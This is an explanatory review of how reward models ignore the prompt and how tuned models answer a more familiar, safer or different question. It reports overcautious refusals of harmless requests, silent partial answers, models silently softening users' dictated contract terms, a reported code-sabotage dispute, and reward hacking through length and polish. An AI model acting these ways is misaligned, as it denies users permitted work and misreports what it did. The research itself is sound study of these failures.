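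The problem starts with how developers collect preference data. A labeller usually compares responses that models generated from the same prompt, so nearly all of them are on topic. For the programmer who asked for suggestions, a typical pair might be a thorough list and a thin one. The labeller picks the thorough list, and the reward model can reproduce that choice by scoring thoroughness alone. The training data rarely includes comparisons where a thin list of suggestions beats a thorough lecture on code style, which would require the reward model to account for what the programmer asked.

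Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in a pair are always on topic, so a reward model may learn patterns in the responses and ignore the prompt. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, for instance, the model can pick the preferred response 80% of the time by counting tokens.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary training doesn't correct this. There are so many possible responses that each pair of responses in a dataset typically appears with only one prompt. Training widens the gap between the two responses' scores, and the loss falls just as far if the reward model widens that gap without using the prompt.

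Both arguments show that the data does little to train a reward model to check the response against the question, but neither proves that reward models ignore prompts. Developers usually build a reward model on top of a language model, which has already learned a lot about which answers go with which questions. Some rejected responses also fail to address the question, as InstructGPT's labellers recorded.

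Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the premise in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained a small network, called a decoder, to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A small error means the response closely reflects the prompt. On 300 preference pairs, the response with the smaller error was the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Two-thirds of those pairs came from math and safety, where the better response is often the correct one or the refusal, but the figure for ordinary helpfulness pairs was still only 53%. The decoder is a crude measure, though, and may miss a subtle change of question.

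### What happens when the question changes

A more direct test keeps each pair of responses and changes the prompt. Mao and co-authors did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, on two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with random ones from the same dataset. Neither response now answered the prompt, so a person would have had little reason to prefer either, yet the gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centered on their original values. The researchers divide a score into the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward, which is the rest.

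The experiment shows that the qualities of the responses largely determine which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, but not that an answer to the wrong question can score higher than an answer to the right one. Suppose a reward model adds points for quality to points for relevance. Under a random prompt, both responses lose their points for relevance, so the gap between them stays the same. Yet the model would still score a relevant response above an equally good irrelevant one.

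*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score solutions to math problems. These models learn from labels of right and wrong rather than from preferences. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions, and the reward model scored them with the original question, with no question, or with the question from another problem. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct in each case, as a percentage averaged over four sets of problems.

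| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Original question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome labels | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step labels | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |

The Salesforce researchers conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on their coherence, and that the question matters little. In the first row, selection raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it, about 70% as much. But a written solution usually includes the question's numbers and describes what is being calculated, so a reward model can recover much of the question from the solution.

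The last column, however, suggests that these reward models do use the question when they have one, at least in math, where a mismatched number is easy to detect. A reward model that ignored the question would have selected just as well when the question came from another problem, but both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection at all. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores more than removing the question did. This is expected if a reward model compares the solution with the question, because the old solution is wrong for the new numbers.

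Lu and co-authors came closest to testing whether reward models favour answers to a different question. They trained an ordinary reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and tested it on rewritten versions of good responses. Two of these versions were long, but only one stayed on the question. The other drifted slightly off it while remaining polite and fluent. The reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time. The test used only 100 helpfulness pairs, so this figure could be off by about ten points either way, but a reward model that detected the drift would have done much better.

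This reward model neither rewarded nor penalised drift from the question. When relevance doesn't affect the score, a small advantage in polish is enough for an answer to the wrong question to score higher, much as polish misled model judges on LLMBar.

### Length as the oldest example

Length is the simplest quality that a reward model can score without using the prompt. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), the standard reference on this, found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length, according to a summary by Xu, Dong and colleagues.

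Later work identified a likely source of the bias in the training data. In a public collection of 700,000 preference pairs, Liu and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time. When they used an ordinary reward model trained on this data to select the best of 64 responses, the selected responses averaged 2,992 characters. The average fell to 1,770 characters with a reward model they trained to rely less on such patterns.

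Reward models can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the question. In another experiment, Liu and co-authors added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase at random to new responses. The ordinary reward model tended to select responses with the phrase more than the corrected one did.

A bias toward length is harder to correct than a bias toward a stock phrase because, as with Arena's votes, length often accompanies useful detail. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* calls it one of the "inevitable" biases, since people usually prefer more detailed answers, which take more words.

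### How benchmarks test for it

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,958 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. In one easy group of 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the worse ones, so a reward model could do well there by recognizing general quality.

The Chat Hard category is more relevant here because most of its pairs come from LLMBar, where many of the wrong responses are good answers to a different instruction. Ordinary reward models do poorly on it. Guessing would score 50%, while Liu and co-authors' model scored 51.5%, Mao and colleagues' scored 50% with Llama 3 8B, and Lu and colleagues' scored 63.4%. The same models scored between 93% and 98% on the ordinary Chat category. This is the best evidence here that a reward model can look very accurate and still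 fail to detect that a response answers the wrong question, though LLMBar's pairs were chosen to be misleading.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, with new prompts written by people. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Two of these bear directly on whether a response fits the request. Focus covers whether the response stays on the user's question, and precise instruction following covers whether it meets exact constraints. Outside the ties subset, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

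Malik and co-authors report that reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from having to pick the good response out of four instead of two. If a reward model scored the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the good response first only 73% of the time. The average also covers factual errors, math and safety. For both reasons, the drop isn't evidence that reward models are insensitive to the prompt. The separate scores on the Focus subset are a better guide for a developer who wants to detect whether a reward model favours answers to a different question.

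### How a small error grows

Tuning can turn a small scoring error into a common behavior. Suppose that, for the programmer's request, the reward model gives a polished lecture on clean code a score of 1.4 and a plain list of suggestions a score of 1.0. From this small gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a labeller would choose the lecture about 60% of the time. The starting model writes only one such lecture for every 50 lists.

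The exact best solution to the tuning objective reweights each response by $e^{\,r/\beta}$, so with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of the lecture become

$$\frac{P(\text{lecture})}{P(\text{list})}=\frac{1}{50}\times e^{(1.4-1.0)/0.1}=\frac{e^{4}}{50}\approx\frac{55}{50}=1.1$$

Tuning has multiplied the lecture's odds by about 55, raising its share of responses from 2% to about 52%. A small error in the reward model's score for this rare response has made it the most likely one.

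The result depends heavily on the penalty weight. With $\beta=0.2$, the odds rise only about sevenfold and the lecture's share reaches 13%, while with $\beta=0.05$ its share reaches 98%. The result also depends on how often the starting model writes the lecture. If it wrote one lecture for every million lists, a penalty weight of 0.1 would still leave the lecture very rare. Training usually stops before it reaches the exact best solution, so the calculation shows which way the reward pushes the model and how strong that push can be.

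Another way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. There is no penalty, and the size of the scoring error makes no difference. The reward model picks a lecture whenever at least one of the N responses is a lecture, which happens 15% of the time with eight responses and 72% of the time with 64. Sampling more responses should improve quality, but here it makes the substitution more common.

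### Training reward models to use the prompt

The most direct remedy is to add the missing comparisons. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues took the two original responses and borrowed four more from two randomly chosen examples. They labeled each original response as better than every borrowed one, and any two borrowed responses as a tie. This produces 14 new comparisons for each original pair. Length and formatting then predict the winner less well, because a long, neatly formatted response now often loses for being off topic.

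The researchers then removed the easy comparisons. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new comparisons and kept only those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000, so they kept roughly a third of the new comparisons they had checked. The ordinary reward model was already within 0.2 of the correct value on the other two-thirds, so its predictions depended at least partly on the prompt.

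The remedy is also limited because a response borrowed at random is usually about something else entirely, such as a recipe in reply to a coding request, so a reward model can reject it by comparing topics. Question substitution is harder to detect because the topic is usually right. For example, a lecture on clean code has a lot in common with suggestions for improving a function. Liu and co-authors cite earlier work on a method called Contrast Instructions, which swaps in similar instructions or responses, and that work found reward models inconsistent on them. These comparisons are closer to what a reward model needs to learn.

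Mao and co-authors leave the data unchanged and divide the reward into its two parts. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the gap between their scores under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $d$ is the number that makes the average preference exactly even once it is subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x)-d)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that would have been likely to produce these two responses. Suppose only two prompts matter, with equal weight, and the gap is 2 under the first and 1 under the second. The prompt-free gap is then $d=1.5$, and the prompt-related gap is 0.5 for the first prompt and $-0.5$ for the second, so most of the reward model's preference for $y_1$ has nothing to do with the prompt. During training, the method updates the reward model first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for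 later.

A test with artificial data shows why this can help. Mao and co-authors copied half of a dataset, added an instruction to each copied prompt to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label so that the response that fit the new instruction was marked as preferred. A reward model had to use the prompt to get both versions right. After ordinary training, the part of the score that didn't depend on the prompt dominated, and RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a reward model trained without the copies. With their method it was 51.6%. Ordinary training therefore failed to separate the two cases even when the prompt stated the difference explicitly, though the reward model was small, with a billion parameters.

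CARP, a method by Lu and co-authors, uses the decoder's error during training to strengthen the influence of the prompt. In the test with the drifting rewrites, it raised the share of correct choices from 50.0% to 64.2%. It also made the reward model less sensitive to length. Between a longer and a shorter version of the same content, the ordinary reward model's choices split about 75 to 25, while those of the model trained with CARP split 52 to 48.

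The table compares each remedy with an ordinary reward model from the same project. The first two columns give accuracy on RewardBench. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval when the reward model selected the best of several responses. The projects used different models and data, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

| Remedy | Chat Hard | RewardBench average | AlpacaEval |
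|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched responses (Liu and colleagues) | 51.5 → 65.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 | 36.9 → 47.7 (best of 8) |
| Prompt-free gap (Mao and colleagues) | 50 → 59 | 72 → 82 | 33.2 → 38.5 (best of 4) |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | 63.4 → 68.9 | 83.1 → 85.4 | 48.3 → 49.9 (best of 8) |

All three remedies raised scores on Chat Hard, but none reached 70%. Training on mismatched responses also lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. CARP lowered accuracy on safety from 89.7% to 88.2%, because it judges a response by how well it reflects the prompt, and a refusal of a harmful request looks off topic by that measure. The researchers had already switched the method off for roughly the most extreme 7% of training pairs to limit this effect. A reward model that favours answers to the exact question can therefore penalize an appropriate refusal.

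### What reaches the tuned model

Better reward models improve the language models tuned with them. Liu and co-authors used direct preference optimization to tune a language model on pairs chosen by each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the corrected one, and the MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10.

But most of this gain may come from fixing the length bias. The raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Liu and co-authors also tested ODIN, an earlier method that corrects reward models for length alone. It achieved about three-quarters of the gain, reaching 48.3% on the length-adjusted measure, and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, at 8.39. These results are good evidence that patterns unrelated to the prompt pass from reward models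 into tuned models, but much weaker evidence about substitution, because a model can stop padding its answers without getting better at answering the right question.

Some newer papers also report benefits after tuning. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates features that should determine the reward from features such as length and flattery, and reports that the tuned models did better on math and dialogue. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines an overall quality score with a rubric for each prompt and program checks. During reinforcement learning, this combination did better on IFEval's constraints than the overall score alone. Writing a rubric for each prompt is a promising way to tie the reward to the question, but IFEval scores can't show whether answers to a different question became less common.

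Counting how often tuned models substitute a different question requires a separate label. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, comes close to providing one. Its judge checks for reward hacking, meaning responses that earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and its criteria include ignoring the query and giving a generic answer. But the same label also covers unnecessary refusals and excessive caution, so a total wouldn't show how often a model answered a different question.

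The evidence is therefore much stronger for reward models than for the models tuned with them. Experiments have directly measured reward models' weak sensitivity to the prompt, and the calculation shows how tuning could amplify it. But none of the tests of the remedies on tuned models counted answers to the wrong question before and after the reward model changed. So when a tuned model answers a different question, the reward model is a plausible cause, but the tuned model may instead have learned the behaviour in pretraining or from the examples it imitated.

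## When do models answer a more familiar or a safer question instead?

A tuned language model sometimes answers a famous question that resembles the user's, or a milder version of what the user asked. Researchers have observed this with altered puzzles, with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and with business documents in which models softened terms the user had dictated. A reward model whose scores depend too little on the question could contribute to all of these, but pretraining, safety training and long reasoning are also possible causes.

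### Solving the original puzzle

Two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive away from each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. How many hours will it take them to meet? They will never meet, but in the schoolbook version they drive toward each other and meet after about 2.3 hours. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Recitation over Reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, failed the altered version in both Chinese and English.

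The problem comes from RoR-Bench, a test set built at ByteDance. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and reasoning problems for children, and altered each one. The altered puzzle had to look almost the same as the original but need a completely different solution, so changing only the numbers didn't count. It also had to have just one reasonable answer. The set has 158 pairs of text puzzles and 57 pairs with images. Each model attempted every text puzzle five times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

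The table gives the percentage of text puzzles that six of the tested configurations solved. For the last two columns, the prompt also guaranteed that the problems contained no mistakes and told the model to follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, literal instruction | Altered, literal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
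| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

Across all 25 configurations, the average drop from the original to the altered puzzles was 52 points.

The models may have assumed that the user had made a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars driving apart will meet has quite possibly miscopied a textbook problem, and OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to give credit for answering the question a user meant to ask. Yan and colleagues added the literal instruction to test this explanation. It helped only a little, leaving an average gap of 47 points, and it cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles by almost half. When a puzzle asked whether a game was fair, for example, models questioned what "fair" meant and wouldn't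 give a definite answer.

Thirty-two of the altered text puzzles have no solution, and no model scored above 15% on these without extra prompting. GPT-4.5 Preview rose from 13.1% to 58.1% when the researchers gave it both the literal instruction and an example of another unsolvable puzzle, so it could evidently recognize many impossible problems when the prompt indicated that they might occur. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3% with the same help.

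These scores probably overstate how often the models answered the original puzzle instead of the altered one. RoR-Bench counts all wrong answers the same way, whether the model answered the original or made some other mistake. The annotators also picked originals that leading models could already solve, but didn't pick the altered versions that way, so scores would probably have dropped somewhat even if no model had answered the wrong puzzle. Selection alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 50 points on problems this easy.

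### Noticing a condition and ignoring it

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested more directly whether a model understands an altered condition and then overrides it. One puzzle starts like Fibonacci's problem about a growing rabbit population but states that the only pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model trained for long reasoning dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and solved Fibonacci's problem. Another prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated that statement as a typo.

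The researchers' test set, ReasoningTrap, has 80 puzzles of this kind and 84 competition mathematics problems. To produce the mathematics problems, a language model wrote five altered versions of each of 220 problems, and a second model and a human annotator kept 84 of the 1,100 results.

A judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and decided whether the tested model had recognized the altered conditions. The table compares the puzzle results, in percent, of models with and without long reasoning. Even the models without long reasoning were prompted to reason step by step.

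| Model | Correct, no long reasoning | Condition noticed | Correct, long reasoning | Condition noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 84.2 | 37.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 86.2 | 38.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 89.3 | 52.8 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 94.1 | 65.6 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 73.0 | 38.4 | 97.7 |

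With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B detected the condition 96% of the time but answered correctly only 37% of the time, so most of its errors can't come from failing to detect the altered words.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning drifted toward the original problem, by measuring whether each paragraph was more like a solution to the original or a solution to the altered version. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then fell sharply. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the share of these paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. This is better evidence of question substitution than a low score, because it shows which problem the model was working on.

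The effect of long reasoning varies a lot between models. It made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than the older model it is paired with. The 80 puzzles also share only ten underlying ideas, so a model that misreads one idea can lose a lot of points.

Cutting the reasoning short raised accuracy on altered problems but sharply lowered it on the originals. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American high school competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original AIME problems it fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, because those problems need long reasoning. Telling the model to trust the problem as written worked better overall. The best of three such hints raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.7% without lowering it on the originals. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly six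 to eight points.

### Memory, tuning or long reasoning?

Four rows of the table compare a single model with its long reasoning switched on and off, so the difference comes from reasoning at length and not from further training, although training taught the model to reason that way. On RoR-Bench, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally badly in both modes. Long reasoning seems to make the substitution worse on some problems, but it can't be the only cause.

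Pretraining is a plausible cause of the rest, since web text contains the famous puzzles many times, nearly always with the same solution. Yan and colleagues describe the failure as reciting that solution. But neither study isolates the effect of pretraining. The term "base" usually means pretrained only, but Jang and colleagues use it for models without long reasoning, most of which are chat models that their developers had already tuned. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't identify which part of reinforcement learning makes reasoning models rigid.

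Preference tuning could contribute by rewarding a model for answering the question the user probably meant, which is the wrong one for these puzzles. One way to separate the causes would be to give an open model such as Olmo 3 altered puzzles after each training stage and count how often it gives the original puzzle's answer.

All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake. The puzzles have also been public since then, and newer models could have trained on them.

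### Refusing a question about violence that nobody asked

A programmer who asks how to kill a Linux process wants to stop a running program. In 2023, some chat models refused requests like this as if they concerned violence. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test suite for refusals of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and found the problem in several leading models. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball, calling the questions "not meaningful", while another version answered them.

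*XSTest* attributes these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models reacted too strongly to words and phrases associated with danger. A system prompt could make a model more or less cautious, but it did not reliably keep the model safe without also making it refuse harmless requests.

These refusals are easier to deal with than a wrong puzzle answer because the user can see at once that something has gone wrong. The programmer can write "terminate" instead of "kill" and try again.

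### From refusals to partial answers

In 2025 OpenAI moved away from training its models simply to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, which judges safety by the content of the response instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, an unsafe response loses reward in proportion to the severity of the harm. A response gains reward for helping directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by pointing to a safer alternative.

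A simplified calculation shows how this encourages partial answers. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score minus a harm score, and a user asks for something dangerous. A full answer has a helpfulness of 1 but a harm of 1.5, for a reward of $-0.5$. A bare refusal scores 0 on both. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail has a helpfulness of 0.5 and no harm, so its reward of 0.5 is the highest of the three. If the request is harmless, the full answer has a higher reward than the partial answer, 1 instead of 0.5.

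But the grader may overestimate the harm. If it assigns a harm score of 0.6 to the full answer to a harmless question, that answer's reward drops to 0.4, and the partial answer gets the higher reward. The error that used to produce a refusal now produces a partial answer, which looks more cooperative and may be harder for the user to recognize as a mistake.

According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful purposes), made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. Human and automated evaluators also preferred the new responses. Part of this evidence comes from comparing GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, with its predecessor o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the method.

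Other researchers want to keep the refusal and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that steers the model toward explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. The user still learns that the model has declined the request, so the model doesn't pass off an alternative as an answer.

### How common are unnecessary refusals now?

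Developers have recently reported low refusal rates for harmless requests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 newsletter review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, thezvi gives a rate of 0.04% for harmless requests with rich context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the company's pre-release tests, states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

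These figures don't measure how much models have improved since *XSTest*. Its requests were deliberately easy to mistake for dangerous ones, while rich context gives a model more evidence that a request is innocent. A count of refusals can also miss a response that answers a safer question without saying so.

Security work is an exception to the general trend. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards, and its *System Card* acknowledges that the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, still raise too many false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8, an older model, instead. A security engineer may then get an answer to the right question from a model they didn't choose, and a refusal count wouldn't show that either.

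### When is a partial answer fair?

Suppose the programmer's process has frozen, and the model responds to the question about killing it by explaining how to save one's work and close a program from its menu. The advice is correct, polite and on topic, but it doesn't work on a frozen program. The model has answered a different question, "How do I close a program safely?" If it had said it was leaving out forced termination because unsaved work could be lost, the programmer could have replied that there was nothing to save.

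A partial answer is fair if it covers part of what the user asked and makes clear which part is missing. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and how to get the most gas out of them, the model should list the combinations to avoid and can decline the rest in one sentence. A page about ventilating bathrooms would not be a fair answer, because it covers neither part of the request.

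When a model leaves out part of an answer, naming that part seems to carry little risk of helping someone with bad intentions, because the user has just asked for it. Explaining the omission in detail is more sensitive, since the explanation might show how to get around the safeguard. But the model can admit that something is missing without giving its full reasons.

Bau Lab (2026), a research group that studied AI agents built on several models, describes an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model subject to content restrictions. When the agent received politically sensitive tasks, including one about a news story on a Hong Kong activist, it returned truncated error messages with no explanation. The user could easily have mistaken the restriction for a technical fault. But the user could at least tell that the task had failed, whereas someone who gets a fluent answer to a safer question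 may believe that it succeeded.

Evaluators could detect these cases by adding a rubric criterion for whether the response includes a note to the user about any part of the request it leaves out. A model judge would still have to notice the omission, and judges tend to miss omissions.

The likely cause is easier to identify when a model answers a safer question than when it answers a more familiar one. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to decline requests on safety grounds, so the habit almost certainly comes from later training, and lexical overfitting describes how that training can go wrong. It is less clear which stage of later training matters most. OpenAI's method combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reason about written safety policies, with reinforcement learning using the new reward, and the comparison of GPT-5 with o3 can't show how much each contributes.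 In a deployed product, the cause may also lie outside the model, such as when a classifier sends a harmless security question elsewhere.

### Changing a clear order without saying so

A sales manager has agreed to give a customer 90 days to pay and asks a model to write the clause. The model writes 30 days, which is more common and better for the manager's company, and doesn't mention the change. The request was clear and harmless. The manager may find out only when the customer complains or when the first invoice is overdue.

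AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often models weaken or alter a user's instructions without flagging the change, which the paper calls a silent instruction override. The study tested 15 models on 145 business prompts from 12 areas, including drafting negotiated payment terms, writing HR policies and updating internal software interfaces. All the instructions were lawful and clear. A model could suggest changes without failing the test if it kept them clearly separate from the main draft.

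AlShikh reports that two models differed greatly from the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions on 62 of the 145 prompts, or 42.8%. The study ran 2,175 evaluations, with one attempt per model on each prompt. The margin of error for that 42.8% is about eight points either way, and even a rate of 35% would be a serious problem for a business. The margin is too wide to rank models with similar rates.

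AlShikh is the study's only author and a co-founder of Writer, a company that sells its own language models to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in how well rival models follow business instructions. This makes an independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

How the study classifies changes matters more. A program can check whether a clause gives the customer 90 days, but deciding whether a draft has "weakened" an instruction often takes judgement. Suppose a user asks for a strict attendance policy and the model adds "except where the law requires otherwise". One grader might call this a silent change, and another might call it ordinary drafting that any employer would expect. The rate could change a lot depending on how graders treat such additions.

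The 42.8% rate also depends on the choice of prompts. If many of the 145 orders contain unusually harsh or one-sided terms, which a model is more likely to soften, the rate in ordinary office work would be much lower. The fault would still be real, since a user with an unusual order is the one who most needs the model to follow it.

Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 follows writing instructions more closely than before. That claim and AlShikh's result could both be true, because a model can follow every instruction about length, tone and layout and still change what a clause commits the company to. The 71-word tram summary similarly met its constraints but left out the budget. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) covers a separate dispute about software, in which a matchmaking company claims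 that Claude removed users' stated preferences from its code, and Anthropic rejects the wider accusations of sabotage.

A silent override fails Anthropic's standard for a disputed bug fix, because the model neither raises a concern nor does what the user asked. The manager also gets no chance to explain that the 90 days were part of a larger deal.

AlShikh's comparison of finished models can't show which stage of training is responsible. Preference tuning could be, because labellers and model judges may prefer a moderate, balanced draft to a harsh one, especially if they pay little attention to the instruction it was meant to follow. Safety training might have a similar effect by making a model less likely to write terms that could hurt someone. Pretraining could also be responsible. Most contracts in a model's training data contain standard terms, so the model may write 30 days for the same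 reason that it makes the two cars meet.

These explanations predict different mistakes, so an experiment could help to tell them apart. Researchers could ask a model for some clauses that are unusually harsh and others that are unusually generous, such as a year to pay with no interest. If the model has learned caution or moderation, it should soften the harsh clauses and mostly leave the generous ones alone. If it is reproducing familiar text, it should change both kinds to be closer to the standard wording. Running the same prompts before and after preference tuning would show whether tuning made these changes more frequent.

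## Why do tuned models guess at unclear requests rather than ask?

Tuned models seldom ask what an unclear request means, even when the user could easily tell them. A model might devote its whole answer to making a function faster when the programmer wanted it easier to read, though the programmer could have answered "Do you mean readability or speed?" in one word. One likely reason is that preference tuning usually rewards a single reply, and a question looks worse than an answer until the user has responded to it.

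### Replaying human conversations

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They counted three kinds of grounding acts, which people use in conversation to establish that they understand each other. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant ("Oh, like a head girl?"). A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

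The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, online English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They treated the supporter, teacher or persuader as the expert. For every message the expert had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the human conversation up to that point and told it to play the expert and write the next message. The history never included the model's own messages, so each comparison is between a person and a model responding to the same conversation. After checking GPT-4's labels against their own, the researchers used it to label the grounding acts in both sets of messages.

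Counting the acts isn't enough, because a model could ask plenty of questions in the wrong places. The researchers therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the person and the model agree about whether to use the act, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses it. Suppose that a supporter asks a follow-up question in 28 of 100 messages, the model asks one in 11, and both ask in five. They agree on 71 messages, the five where both ask and the 66 where neither does. They would agree on about 67 by chance, so kappa is $(0.71-0.67)/(1-0.67)\approx0.12$, close to GPT-3.5's actual result.

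| Conversations | Grounding act | People, % of messages | GPT-3.5, % of messages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| | Clarifying question | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| English lessons | Follow-up question | 12.0 | 11.6 | 0.17 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| | Clarifying question | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
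| Persuasion | Follow-up question | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| | Clarifying question | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. Only three of the nine kappas, which measure how much the model and people agreed beyond chance on where to put these acts, were reliably above zero. People don't fully agree with each other either. On the emotional support chats, kappa between people averaged about 0.37.

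Clarifying questions, the act that matters most for unclear requests, were rare even among people. Only about 0.3% of persuaders' messages asked one, so it means very little that the model asked none there. The settings also differ from most requests to an assistant. Offering advice too early can harm someone who needs support, but someone who asks for a function to be improved mostly just wants the improved code.

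### What each stage of training changed

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated the emotional support test at ten points during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during direct preference optimization. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell for all three acts during preference optimization. The correlation there between training steps and kappa was $-0.70$ for follow-up questions, $-0.89$ for acknowledgements and $-0.78$ for clarifying questions, where $-1$ would be a perfectly straight decline.

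The training data suggests why the two stages differed. Only about 12% of the fine-tuning conversations contained a question from the assistant, so the model had few examples to imitate, and imitation never compares asking a question with giving an answer. The preference data does include that comparison, and the preferred responses contained questions less often than the rejected ones (about 13.8% compared with 18.4%).

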